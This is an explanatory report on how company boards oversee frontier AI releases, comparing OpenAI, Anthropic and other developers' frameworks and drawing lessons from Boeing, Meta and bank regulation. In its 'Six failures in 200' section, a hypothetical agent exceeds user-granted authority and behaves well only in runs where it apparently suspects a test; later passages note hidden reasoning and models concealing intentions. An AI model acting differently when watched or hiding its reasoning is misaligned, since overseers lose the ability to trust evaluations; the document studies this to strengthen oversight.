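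The reviewers rate three other commitments "potentially noncompliant", including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues and the promise of staff and resources. The evidence that directors broke the rule is weak. The breach shows that OpenAI's precautions failed, but careful people who ignore profit can also make bad decisions, and no document or testimony shows a director weighing shareholders' returns against safety. On staff and resources, the reviewers found no public sign that anyone works full time on helping the Foundation oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grant programs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company is the part that "ensures safety".

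Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and the Foundation does not do safety research, but his description leaves out the one function that the attorneys general fought to keep there. The committee has the right to demand engineers from the company but has no visible staff of its own, so it seems not to have asked for much.

One point in the review was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The agreements required a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, and Christiano's appointment on 9 September met that requirement about six weeks early.

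California has since gone beyond asking questions. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the attack was "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the defendants include both the company and the Foundation that oversees it. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, not for breach of the 2025 agreement. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents as a single violation, which it might not, each defendant would owe about $200,000, so the court orders California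 is seeking matter far more than the fines. No court has ruled yet.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's safeguards focus on how board members are chosen, and the company has been less specific about what the directors do. According to its 2026 prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so if shareholders elect the other three directors by ordinary majority vote, the founders can choose all three.

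The four directors chosen by the trust are a majority of the seven-member board, so they could stop a release by voting together. It is unclear when they would get the chance, because the prospectus contains no clear statement of who has the final say on releasing a model.

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force for most of 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to share the decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

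Under those rules, Anthropic's board set limits but was only informed about each release. Approving the policy is a real power, which OpenAI's committee formally lacks. But directors who hear about a decision shortly before a launch have to object on their own initiative, with no set procedure, and against a chief executive who is also a director.

The two companies also differ in what their directors may take into account. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and Delaware law ordinarily requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. An Anthropic director could properly count a quarter's lost revenue as a reason not to delay a release, while an OpenAI director could not. But people with no financial stake in Anthropic choose most of its directors, while the OpenAI Foundation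 is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Nobody has shown which protection works better. There appears to be no public record of Anthropic's board stopping or changing a release.

### Twelve frameworks compared

Most developers give their directors less than either company does. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

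OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on board-level oversight. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

These numbers measure what companies have written down, so a company could score very well for a committee that never meets. A board that questions managers hard about every launch would score nothing if the company's framework did not mention it. The scores still show that few companies have made a public promise about their directors that anyone could hold them to.

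The events of 2026 also change how to read OpenAI's 90% score. The committee now has a state agreement behind it and a sworn account of its use, which matter more than the framework's wording. But the newer framework, which SB 53 makes enforceable, only lets the committee see material updates and would probably score much lower by itself. Anthropic's score is based on a policy that the company has since replaced.

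Under the framework Naver published in 2024, a working group on risk management decides which AI issues to raise with the directors, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on those. Formally, this goes further than OpenAI's veto, because no issue that reaches the directors is settled until they act. But the directors decide only the issues the working group raises, and there is no public record of them refusing anything.

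Under Google's framework, as of early 2025, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to internal councils of managers and staff, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework of February 2025 leaves the decision to senior leaders after staff have assessed the remaining risk. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts, has no part in it. Microsoft's framework from the same month gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and mentions that the company's general governance, including internal audit and board oversight, also applies. xAI's risk management framework, from August 2025, discusses assigning staff as "risk owners" and sets out no role for directors. Since xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, any board with authority over its models would be SpaceX's.

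The table places each company at the highest level of involvement that its public documents support. Any of these boards may do more in private.

| Company | Who decides on a release | What directors can do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Demand reports, halt a release, reverse a decision | Holding a veto, possibly giving prior approval |
| Naver | Directors, for issues passed up to them | Make the final decision on those issues | Giving prior approval, in those cases only |
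| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Approve the policy and hear of decisions before release | Setting limits |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | Exercise general oversight, with internal audit | Being informed |
| Google | Management councils | Nothing specific to releases | Being informed, at most |
| Meta | Senior leaders | Nothing specific to releases | Being informed, at most |
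| SpaceX (xAI) | Not stated | Nothing specific to releases | None documented |

OpenAI is so far ahead of the other American companies largely because it began as a charity. Its own 2024 proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and the committee kept its power because two attorneys general had the legal standing to insist on it. The attorneys general have no comparable authority over Google, Meta or Microsoft, which were ordinary businesses from the start, so their boards would have to give themselves such a power voluntarily.

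## How could directors learn enough to judge the evidence?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but only if its members hear about a problem and can tell that it is serious. Most boards are badly placed to do either. In *Closing the Information Gap*, Davis (2019) writes that management has a "virtual continuous monopoly" on data about how the company performs. The typical board has no staff of its own, so it relies on a company secretary or general counsel who works for management. When Carlos Ghosn ran Nissan, its board meetings lasted 19 minutes on average.

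The gap in what directors know would exist even if everyone were honest. Testing a frontier model produces far more material than a director could read, so somebody has to choose what goes into the board's papers, and that person has usually spent months working toward the launch.

### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until late 2023, when she left after voting to dismiss Altman. In a podcast interview covered in Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024), she said that nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Altman did not disclose his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he gave directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions,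 which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked.

Toner said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for every incident (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors took years to conclude that they could not believe him.

OpenAI's new board did not accept this account. Its chair, Bret Taylor, pointed to an outside review, which had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new directors also said they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of "nearly daily contact with the company" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). In May 2026, under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Altman rejected testimony depicting him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026,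 *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

These replies mostly don't address whether the board learned of ChatGPT's launch late. The review explained why the old directors dismissed Altman, and the new directors were describing their own dealings with him. On ChatGPT, they said it was a research project built on a model that had already been available for eight months. Toner has since repeated the claim in sworn testimony, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the launch. Neither witness is neutral, since Toner helped to dismiss Altman and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Still,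 it is hard to doubt that outside directors learned of the launch late.

The new directors' explanation is somewhat persuasive, because OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. A manager who told the board only about important launches could have left it out in good faith. That is a good reason not to let managers decide which launches are important. A rule that every new product goes to the board would have covered ChatGPT.

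Toner's claim about safety processes is more serious and harder for outsiders to check. Directors may notice when a report is missing, but a wrong report gives them no reason to ask for another.

More technical knowledge would not have fixed this. The board already included Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the field's best-known scientists. Toner testified that the move against Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns, and he later wrote the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Sutskever came to regret his part in the dismissal and backed Altman's return. The other directors therefore learned much of what they knew because one insider decided to tell them.

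### Six failures in 200

Suppose management does hand over an accurate result. Larkmoor has built an agent that handles customers' email and accounts. Its release committee has ruled that the agent may exceed its authority, meaning do something the user has not permitted, in no more than 5% of test runs. The safety group runs 200 tests, and the agent exceeds its authority in six. The committee gets a slide showing a measured rate of 3%, a limit of 5% and the word "pass".

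Six failures is a small number, and another 200 runs might easily have produced three or ten. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate at least 95% of the time if the testers repeated the test many times. Here the interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the agent's true failure rate may be well below the limit or somewhat above it.

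The committee could ask for 300 more runs, which would probably cost little for an automated test. With 15 failures in 500, the measured rate would still be 3%, but the top of the interval would fall to about 4.9%, just under the limit. The directors should also settle whether their 5% limit referred to the measured rate or the true one, which they may never have discussed.

More runs will not help if the tests are unlike real use. Suppose the testers ran 20 tasks ten times each, and all six failures came from one task, in which the agent found a customer's account locked. The agent then broke the rules in 60% of its attempts at that task, and the interval is close to meaningless because the 200 runs were not 200 separate pieces of evidence. The release decision then depends on how often customers' accounts are locked, which nobody has measured. The directors also need to know what the agent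 did in those six runs, since opening the wrong folder is much less serious than moving money. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a 3% failure rate means 30,000 breaches daily.

The agent may also have recognized that it was being tested. Testers look for this in the chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning. Suppose the notes show that the agent suspected a test in 120 of the 200 runs and behaved perfectly in all 120. The six failures then fall in the other 80 runs, a rate of 7.5%, which is over the limit. That rate is uncertain (the interval runs from about 3% to 16%), and the 120 tasks may have been easier. But a committee that saw only the slide would not know that the agent's suspicions needed discussing.

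Reading the notes may become less reliable. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models' design so they can think for longer before writing each piece of their chain of thought, which may hide more of their reasoning. A director who hears that the agent showed no sign of suspicion should ask whether the testers could have seen one.

If managers proposed the 5% limit after an early version of the agent had scored 4%, they chose it to fit the product, and the committee learns little from it about what is safe. The failure rate also depends on how someone decided to define exceeding authority. A stricter grader reading the same 200 transcripts might have counted 14 failures, or 7%.

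A director can learn to ask all this in a day or two, since the arithmetic is not difficult, but judging the answers is much harder. An experienced tester who was told that the tasks were "representative of expected use" would want to see them, while a former bank executive might reasonably accept the answer.

### Directors who are experts

The obvious remedy is to appoint directors who could have run the test themselves. Ammanath, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, advises boards to recruit someone who has led successful AI projects, which is sensible for a retailer or an insurer. A frontier developer already has plenty of people who can put AI into use, so its board instead needs someone who has spent years finding out how tests go wrong.

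Two OpenAI directors fit this description. Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano is one of its members. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He did early work on training models with human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to shape its behavior. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and evaluated frontier models for the US government. Either man could question the safety group about its 200 runs without a briefing.

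Christiano and Kolter are also separate from the commercial business, as the only two Foundation directors without a seat on the company's board. Christiano is a non-voting observer on that board, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and Kolter may attend its meetings, so both can hear what its directors hear without owing duties to the company's shareholders.

Christiano's independence is less clear-cut in other respects. He used to work for the company he oversees, and he is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal has to be that broad because an OpenAI director should not evaluate its competitors' models either, but it means the government loses his help with the work he knows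 best.

Financial News (2026) reported that his appointment also fed suspicion that AI companies hire from government and academia to influence policy. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI gained such influence from hiring Christiano. On the day he joined, Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee, whose proceedings are confidential, does not yet meet that standard.

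Few people could do this job with no ties. The best way to learn how frontier models behave under test is to work with them, which usually means working for a developer, a government agency that tests its models, or an evaluator that depends on its cooperation. University researchers are more independent but often have less access. A ban on past employment would have excluded Christiano, so it is better to forbid current financial ties and publish past ones. Even with that rule, if the seven developers compared in the previous section each wanted two such directors, they would need fourteen, and everyone they hired away from a government agency or an independent evaluator would weaken an outside check on the same companies.

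Filling a board with experts has its own risk. Drawing on the turmoil at OpenAI, Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, suggests that AI companies need more "cognitive distance" than ordinary companies do. Board Agenda (2023) explains the term as the difference between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. Tallarita thinks the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little because it contained so many AI experts, and that its replacement, with more people from mainstream business, may also have had too little. He also wants boardroom norms to "aggressively reward time commitment" and open-minded discussion.

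His diagnosis of the old board is doubtful. By Toner's account, the directors' main problem was a lack of information, and they can hardly have shared Altman's outlook. His advice is still good. A researcher on Larkmoor's committee would ask whether the agent recognized the test, but it might take someone who has run a hospital to ask who will deal with 30,000 breaches a day.

### Training the rest

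On a committee of five, one or two experts can't win a vote unless other members understand their argument or defer to them. Surveys suggest that many directors would have to defer. In a global survey cited in McKinsey's *The AI reckoning*, 66% of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, and nearly a third said AI was not on the agenda. *Managing Legal Risk In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, in which 36% of boards had a formal framework for governing AI and only 6% had set measures for management to report.

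Most of these directors serve at companies that use AI, and a grocery chain's board may need little more than a policy on chatbots. The figures are therefore almost no guide to the boards of companies that build frontier models, and no survey appears to have covered those boards. But the figures describe the people from whom developers would recruit non-expert directors.

Ammanath suggests guest speakers, classes, reading, and AI tools that explain the subject in plain language. These are inexpensive, and a session on a case like the 200 runs would probably do more good than a lecture on how neural networks work. The choice of teacher matters, because directors trained by the safety group will learn to see its tests the way it does. Training also becomes outdated quickly, because testers keep changing their methods as the models change.

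### Advisers and permanent staff

Boards already hire lawyers and bankers for big transactions, and a release committee could hire a testing expert too, with the usual legal protection for relying on expert advice. Davis warns that such advisers may be loyal to the executives, who are often a better source of future work than the board. An adviser who arrives three weeks before a launch also has to spend much of that time learning the company's systems.

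A permanent board staff would already know the company's AI systems. Davis names three companies that moved in this direction, each after a crisis. AIG gave its board a separate secretary after the financial crisis, BP enlarged its board's secretariat after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Nissan promised an office for the board after Carlos Ghosn's downfall. Davis offers no evidence on whether the changes worked.

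Gilson and Gordon go further with Board 3.0, a board whose directors are "thickly informed, well-resourced, and highly motivated". They take the idea partly from private equity, where an investment firm that buys a company puts its own people on the board and has a strong reason to study the business closely. They offer the model as an option, particularly for very complex companies whose failure would hurt the wider economy, such as banks. Frontier AI developers fit that description well.

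Gilson and Gordon also explain why the usual fixes fail. More directors make a board unwieldy, and more committees split information among directors. Longer hours call for higher pay, which may make directors reluctant to annoy the managers who influence their selection. JPMorgan Chase had the recommended small board of independent directors, but it still lost $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" affair on trades meant to reduce the bank's risk.

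Their third ingredient, motivation, would work badly at an AI developer. Private equity directors work hard because they make a lot of money if the company's value rises, and a director with that incentive would lean toward release. An AI developer should copy the information and the resources but not the pay tied to the company's value.

At Larkmoor this might mean five engineers whom the release committee hires, pays and can dismiss. They would have access to the raw test records, sit in on the safety group's meetings and rerun a sample of its tests. By the time the directors saw the slide with 3% on it, the engineers would have read the 200 transcripts and noticed that every failure came from one task. The company could house them in its internal audit team, provided the committee kept control over their hiring, pay and dismissal.

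OpenAI's Foundation has a right to ask the company for staff, but borrowed employees still depend on the company for their careers, and few people would write a harsh report on a manager they expect to work for again. Davis lists three objections to giving a board its own staff: cost, friction with management, and the chance that the staff end up relying on management anyway. Cost hardly matters to a company that spends billions on training. The last objection is the most serious, because the board's engineers would see the safety group every day and might come to share its view of what is normal. Fixed terms would help, but would also make good people harder to hire.

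### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators are harder for a company to co-opt, and they can compare one developer with another. In an SRF interview, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, the former OpenAI board member called for companies to let independent examiners test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim.

But evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. One, Tomek Korbak, had been coordinating with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI replied that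 all three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Understanding AI argues that the remaining employees can't either, so a careful employee may now tell an evaluator less. A board committee could reduce this problem by engaging the evaluator directly and giving it a list of employees who are free to talk. It could also require the company to get the committee's agreement before dismissing anyone on the list. This requirement would be an unusual but narrow intrusion into personnel matters.

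### AI that reads the evidence

An AI system could read all 200 transcripts in minutes and flag every run in which the agent seemed to suspect a test. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, think such tools could greatly narrow the information gap. If directors had an AI system with access to all the company's data, they could find out almost anything about the company.

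They also see drawbacks. Companies that give directors much more information report that preparation takes longer, because everyone then expects directors to have read it. The tools would raise many warnings, and a director who finds one may have a legal duty to follow it up, so a company's lawyers might prefer that she not look. Larcker and colleagues also worried that AI would make arithmetic mistakes. That is less of a concern now than it was in March 2025, but it is still hard to notice when a fluent summary omits the one important transcript.

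Managers will have the same AI tools as directors. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how this could affect boards. Chief executives share information with directors partly to get good advice, so a chief executive who can get advice from an AI system has less reason to share. In the model, companies respond by appointing less independent boards, which chief executives are more willing to confide in. Directors' own use of AI only partly offsets these effects. The model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and applies best to boards that depend on the chief executive's goodwill. A committee with a right to see the test records, and staff who can open them, would be less affected.

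An AI developer's board has a further problem because the obvious tool for reviewing evidence is the company's own model. If Larkmoor's directors use one Larkmoor model to check another, both may have the same blind spot, and a model that hides its intentions might be unreliable for checking whether its successor does too. Using a competitor's service would mean sending it Larkmoor's secrets. The committee could instead run an open model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable of interpreting the evidence.

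### Counting the hours

American directors report spending an average of only 242 hours a year on board work. Nobody seems to have measured how long a director needs to review a frontier model, so the following figures are estimates. If Larkmoor's release file runs to 400 pages and a careful reader manages 25 pages an hour, reading it would take 16 hours. Written questions and their answers might take another four hours, the hearing six, and deliberation and the vote four, for a total of 30 hours per release.

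The number of releases is just as uncertain. By one estimate, major models appear about every 110 days, or about three times a year, but OpenAI planned to release a successor to Astra only weeks after Astra. A committee that also reviews significant new powers, removed safeguards and the first internal use of each model could easily face eight or twelve decisions a year. The table shows the hours each member would need, with the share of the 242-hour average in brackets.

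| Decisions a year | 15 hours each | 30 hours each | 60 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 (19%) | 90 (37%) | 180 (74%) |
| 8 | 120 (50%) | 240 (99%) | 480 (198%) |
| 12 | 180 (74%) | 360 (149%) | 720 (298%) |

Eight decisions at 30 hours each would take a member of the release committee 240 hours, about as long as a director normally works in a year on all board business, including the accounts, executive pay and strategy. Doing both jobs would take about 480 hours, or twelve full working weeks. A retired director could manage that, but a professor or serving executive would find it hard. In 2024, OpenAI's new directors showed that a board can work far more than the usual hours for a while. But even an hour of contact with managers every working day would come to only about 250 hours a year, and such contact isn't the same as reading evidence.

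Five directors who each work the average 242 hours a year supply 1,210 hours, while five full-time engineers supply about 9,000. With three releases a year, committee members could read the whole file for each release themselves and use the engineers to check it. With twelve releases, they would mostly be reading summaries, so they should at least make sure that the people who write the summaries work for the board.

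## What did closer board oversight achieve in other industries?

After serious failures, courts or regulators pressed Boeing, Meta and the largest American banks to involve their directors more closely in management's work. Directors at Boeing and Meta ended up seeing much more than before. It is harder to show that the products became safer, and Boeing had another alarming failure after its reforms.

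### Boeing before and after the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software, responding to a faulty sensor, forced their noses down. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, allowed the suit to proceed. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), she found that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports.

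The directors had the power to order Boeing to stop delivering the aircraft the day after the first crash, but they depended on what managers chose to tell them. Their first call about the crash came weeks later, and attendance was optional.

Boeing settled a shareholder derivative suit in November 2021. Its insurers paid the company $237.5 million, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the shareholders. The settlement provided for an independent Aerospace Safety Committee on the board and at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. It barred the chief executive from chairing the board and required the company's chief safety and compliance officers to report to the new committee. An ombudsperson would hear employees' safety concerns for five years, but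 would report to the chief safety officer, a manager.

These terms mostly affected how well the directors were informed. They did not require the committee to approve anything before an aircraft left the factory.

### What Boeing's directors saw

The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Its members were independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as engineering and aviation. They received a register of manufacturing risks, reports on safety incidents (within 24 hours where practicable), and updates on Speak Up, a channel for employees to raise concerns. The full board discussed safety at every meeting.

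Many of the factory's weaknesses appeared in these papers. Directors read that Boeing had a "new and inexperienced workforce" and that fuselages from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, were arriving with defects that Boeing's staff had to repair. They read that employees were stamping manufacturing steps as complete without having met the requirements. In 2022 managers rated this practice a moderate risk, looked for its causes and introduced compulsory training. In 2023 they reported that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it.

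That September, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, repaired defective rivets on a 737 MAX fuselage. To reach the rivets, they removed four bolts and opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. They did not put the bolts back. Nobody recorded that the plug had been opened, so no inspector checked it. On 5 January 2024, the plug blew off an Alaska Airlines plane at about 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries.

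A report compiled from records cannot include an unrecorded job, but the underlying problem was not new. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found "repetitive and systemic" failures in how Boeing handled the removal of parts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not made sure that Boeing fixed them, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Boeing's directors had read that the FAA was sending the company letters of investigation and formal notices. Zurn found nothing in the complaint to show that they knew what the letters were about, but any member of the committee could have asked to read them.

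The directors also knew little about conditions on the factory floor. In 2023 and early 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing staff. The panel's report for the FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, describes a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture. Employees doubted that Boeing's Speak Up reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their own managers, and a manager could end up investigating a complaint from within his own reporting line. In December 2023 managers told the committee that Speak Up reports had fallen that year. Given the panel's interviews, distrust is at least as likely an explanation for the drop as fewer problems.

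Directors control executive pay, and the panel's most damaging finding for the board was that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. Boeing also counted how many employees had completed its safety training without measuring whether they had learned anything. The FAA later agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

### How far the reforms worked

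The board reacted much faster in 2024 than in 2018. The committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more the following week, and some of its members planned to join an inspection of the factory, which took place on 18 January. But the FAA took the strongest measures. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours, and on 24 January it barred Boeing from raising 737 production above 38 a month.

Boeing had recognised the risks of building too fast before the accident. In December 2022 managers coded staffing, quality and suppliers as yellow or red risks for 737 production, and told directors that they had postponed the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. The following April they described the planned increase as "proceeding with manageable risk". Directors understandably accepted this, because each report presented a problem together with a plan to deal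 with it.

Zurn dismissed the suit over the door plug in August 2026 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as reducing directors' exposure to liability, and Debevoise calls it "a practical roadmap for engaged boards". The ruling is a good guide to avoiding liability but much less useful as a guide to safety, because the NTSB judged Boeing's safety management system, which produced many of the committee's reports, inadequate for the two years before the accident.

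The reforms may still have prevented other accidents. They gave directors more information and helped them respond faster in an emergency, but they did not lead the board to find the door plug hazard in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reports the NTSB's view that Boeing and the FAA had improved training and processes since the blowout.

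An AI developer's board could easily repeat the experience. Suppose Larkmoor's committee hears each quarter that some test logs are incomplete, that the problem is moderate and that management has a plan. Every report would be accurate, but none would require a decision. The committee would do better to agree in advance how many quarters without improvement it will accept before it stops approving releases.

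### Meta's privacy committee

Meta's case is closer to AI in that the company changes its products constantly. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, put the company, then called Facebook, under an order governing users' privacy. In 2019 the FTC accused it of breaking that order and of separately misleading users, including about how it would use phone numbers they had provided for a security feature. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a new order, which took effect after a federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also resolved claims that the company's officers and directors had violated the 2012 order.

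The new order required Facebook's board to have a privacy committee. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) explains that only independent directors would sit on the committee and that an outside assessor would report to it directly. The company chooses the assessor with the FTC's approval, according to JD Supra. The assessor may not base conclusions on management's assertions, and managers may not attend the committee's meetings with the assessor. The assessments take place every two years for 20 years.

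The company must also carry out and document a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has to consider the main privacy risks every quarter and certify that the company is complying. According to the majority statement from the FTC (2019), a false certificate could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the FTC made sure that he could not choose or remove the committee's members on his own.

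This is a strong version of independent checking, the third of the six levels, but not a veto. Staff review the products, managers decide whether to launch them, and the committee oversees the system.

In 2023 the FTC proposed a stricter order, alleging that Facebook had also broken the 2020 one. Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off an app's access to a person's data if that person had not used the app for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data. The FTC alleged that this promise was false from April 2018 and breached the order once it took effect in 2020. It also alleged misrepresentations about Messenger Kids, where coding errors let children join group chats with people their parents had not approved. But the FTC dated those misrepresentations to between December 2017 and July 2019, before the committee existed, so they are not evidence against the committee.

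The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy program complied fully. This would have added something close to prior approval by an outsider to a system that already had an independent committee and an independent assessor.

### The suit against Meta's directors

Meta's shareholders sued for $8 billion over the earlier period, claiming that the directors had let the company violate the 2012 order. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day. The court later approved a $190 million payment, about 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought. Shiman, in a post listed on the *Duty of Oversight* page, thinks the trial may have been the first in Delaware of an oversight claim against a public company's director.

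No judge decided whether the directors had failed, and the suit provides no evidence about the privacy committee, which was created later. It does show how slowly liability works. Shareholders first sued in 2018, but the directors did not face trial until seven years after the scandal, by which time a frontier developer could have released twenty models. The FTC had changed the company's governance five years before the trial.

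Meta also shows how a company can review frequent changes without directors reading about each one. Staff do the reviews, and the committee checks whether they do them properly. The weakness of this arrangement is the number of reviews staff must do. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to have AI handle up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks, while the company said people would still decide new and complex cases. AI developers will face the same pressure to automate, and their committees should know which reviews no human has read.

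### Banks that must challenge their managers

American bank regulators have both pushed directors to confront management and worried that supervisors were giving them too much of management's work.

In response to the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted "heightened standards" in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Directors should "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management's proposals that could take the bank beyond the risk limits the board has approved or endanger its soundness. The bank's risk managers and auditors must have unrestricted access to the board. If a bank falls short, the OCC can demand an improvement plan and enforce it.

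In terms of the six levels, this combines a limit with an instruction to use a veto. Managers do not need the board's agreement for ordinary decisions, but directors who see a proposal that would break the limit must veto it, not just express concern.

Wells Fargo was large enough for the standards to apply from the start. In May 2015 its managers told the board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed 230 employees for improper sales practices. The real total was about 5,300, as the directors learned in September 2016, when regulators fined the bank because staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. This account comes from an investigation that the bank's independent directors published in 2017, and they had some interest in blaming management. Even so, requiring directors to challenge managers achieves little if managers give them a figure less than a twentieth of the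 real one.

The Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, then imposed a limit that the board had not. In February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing until its governance and risk management improved, and it kept the limit until June 2025.

Banks had complained that supervisors were giving directors too many tasks. In 2017 the Federal Reserve largely agreed, saying that its expectations of boards and senior managers had become hard to tell apart and that directors were spending a lot of time on matters outside their main responsibilities. Its 2021 guidance, for companies with at least $100 billion in assets, focuses on whether boards set strategy and the level of acceptable risk, tell managers what information the board needs, hold managers accountable, support independent risk and audit staff, and keep their own membership capable. Related guidance directs examiners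 to send most of their findings to management.

The Federal Reserve still expects directors to challenge managers and hold them accountable, but it no longer expects them to act as a second layer of management. Its guidance is also weaker than the OCC's standards, because examiners cannot enforce guidance as law. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight.

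Neither change came with a measurement of whether closer board involvement had made banks safer. The idea most worth borrowing for AI is a duty to oppose decisions that would break a set limit. Larkmoor's release committee already has such a duty, since it must refuse a launch that breaks the 5% limit. The bank version works better because banks and supervisors mostly agree on how to measure capital or bad loans, whereas Larkmoor's two teams of testers could not agree on a failure rate.

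### Studies of board committees

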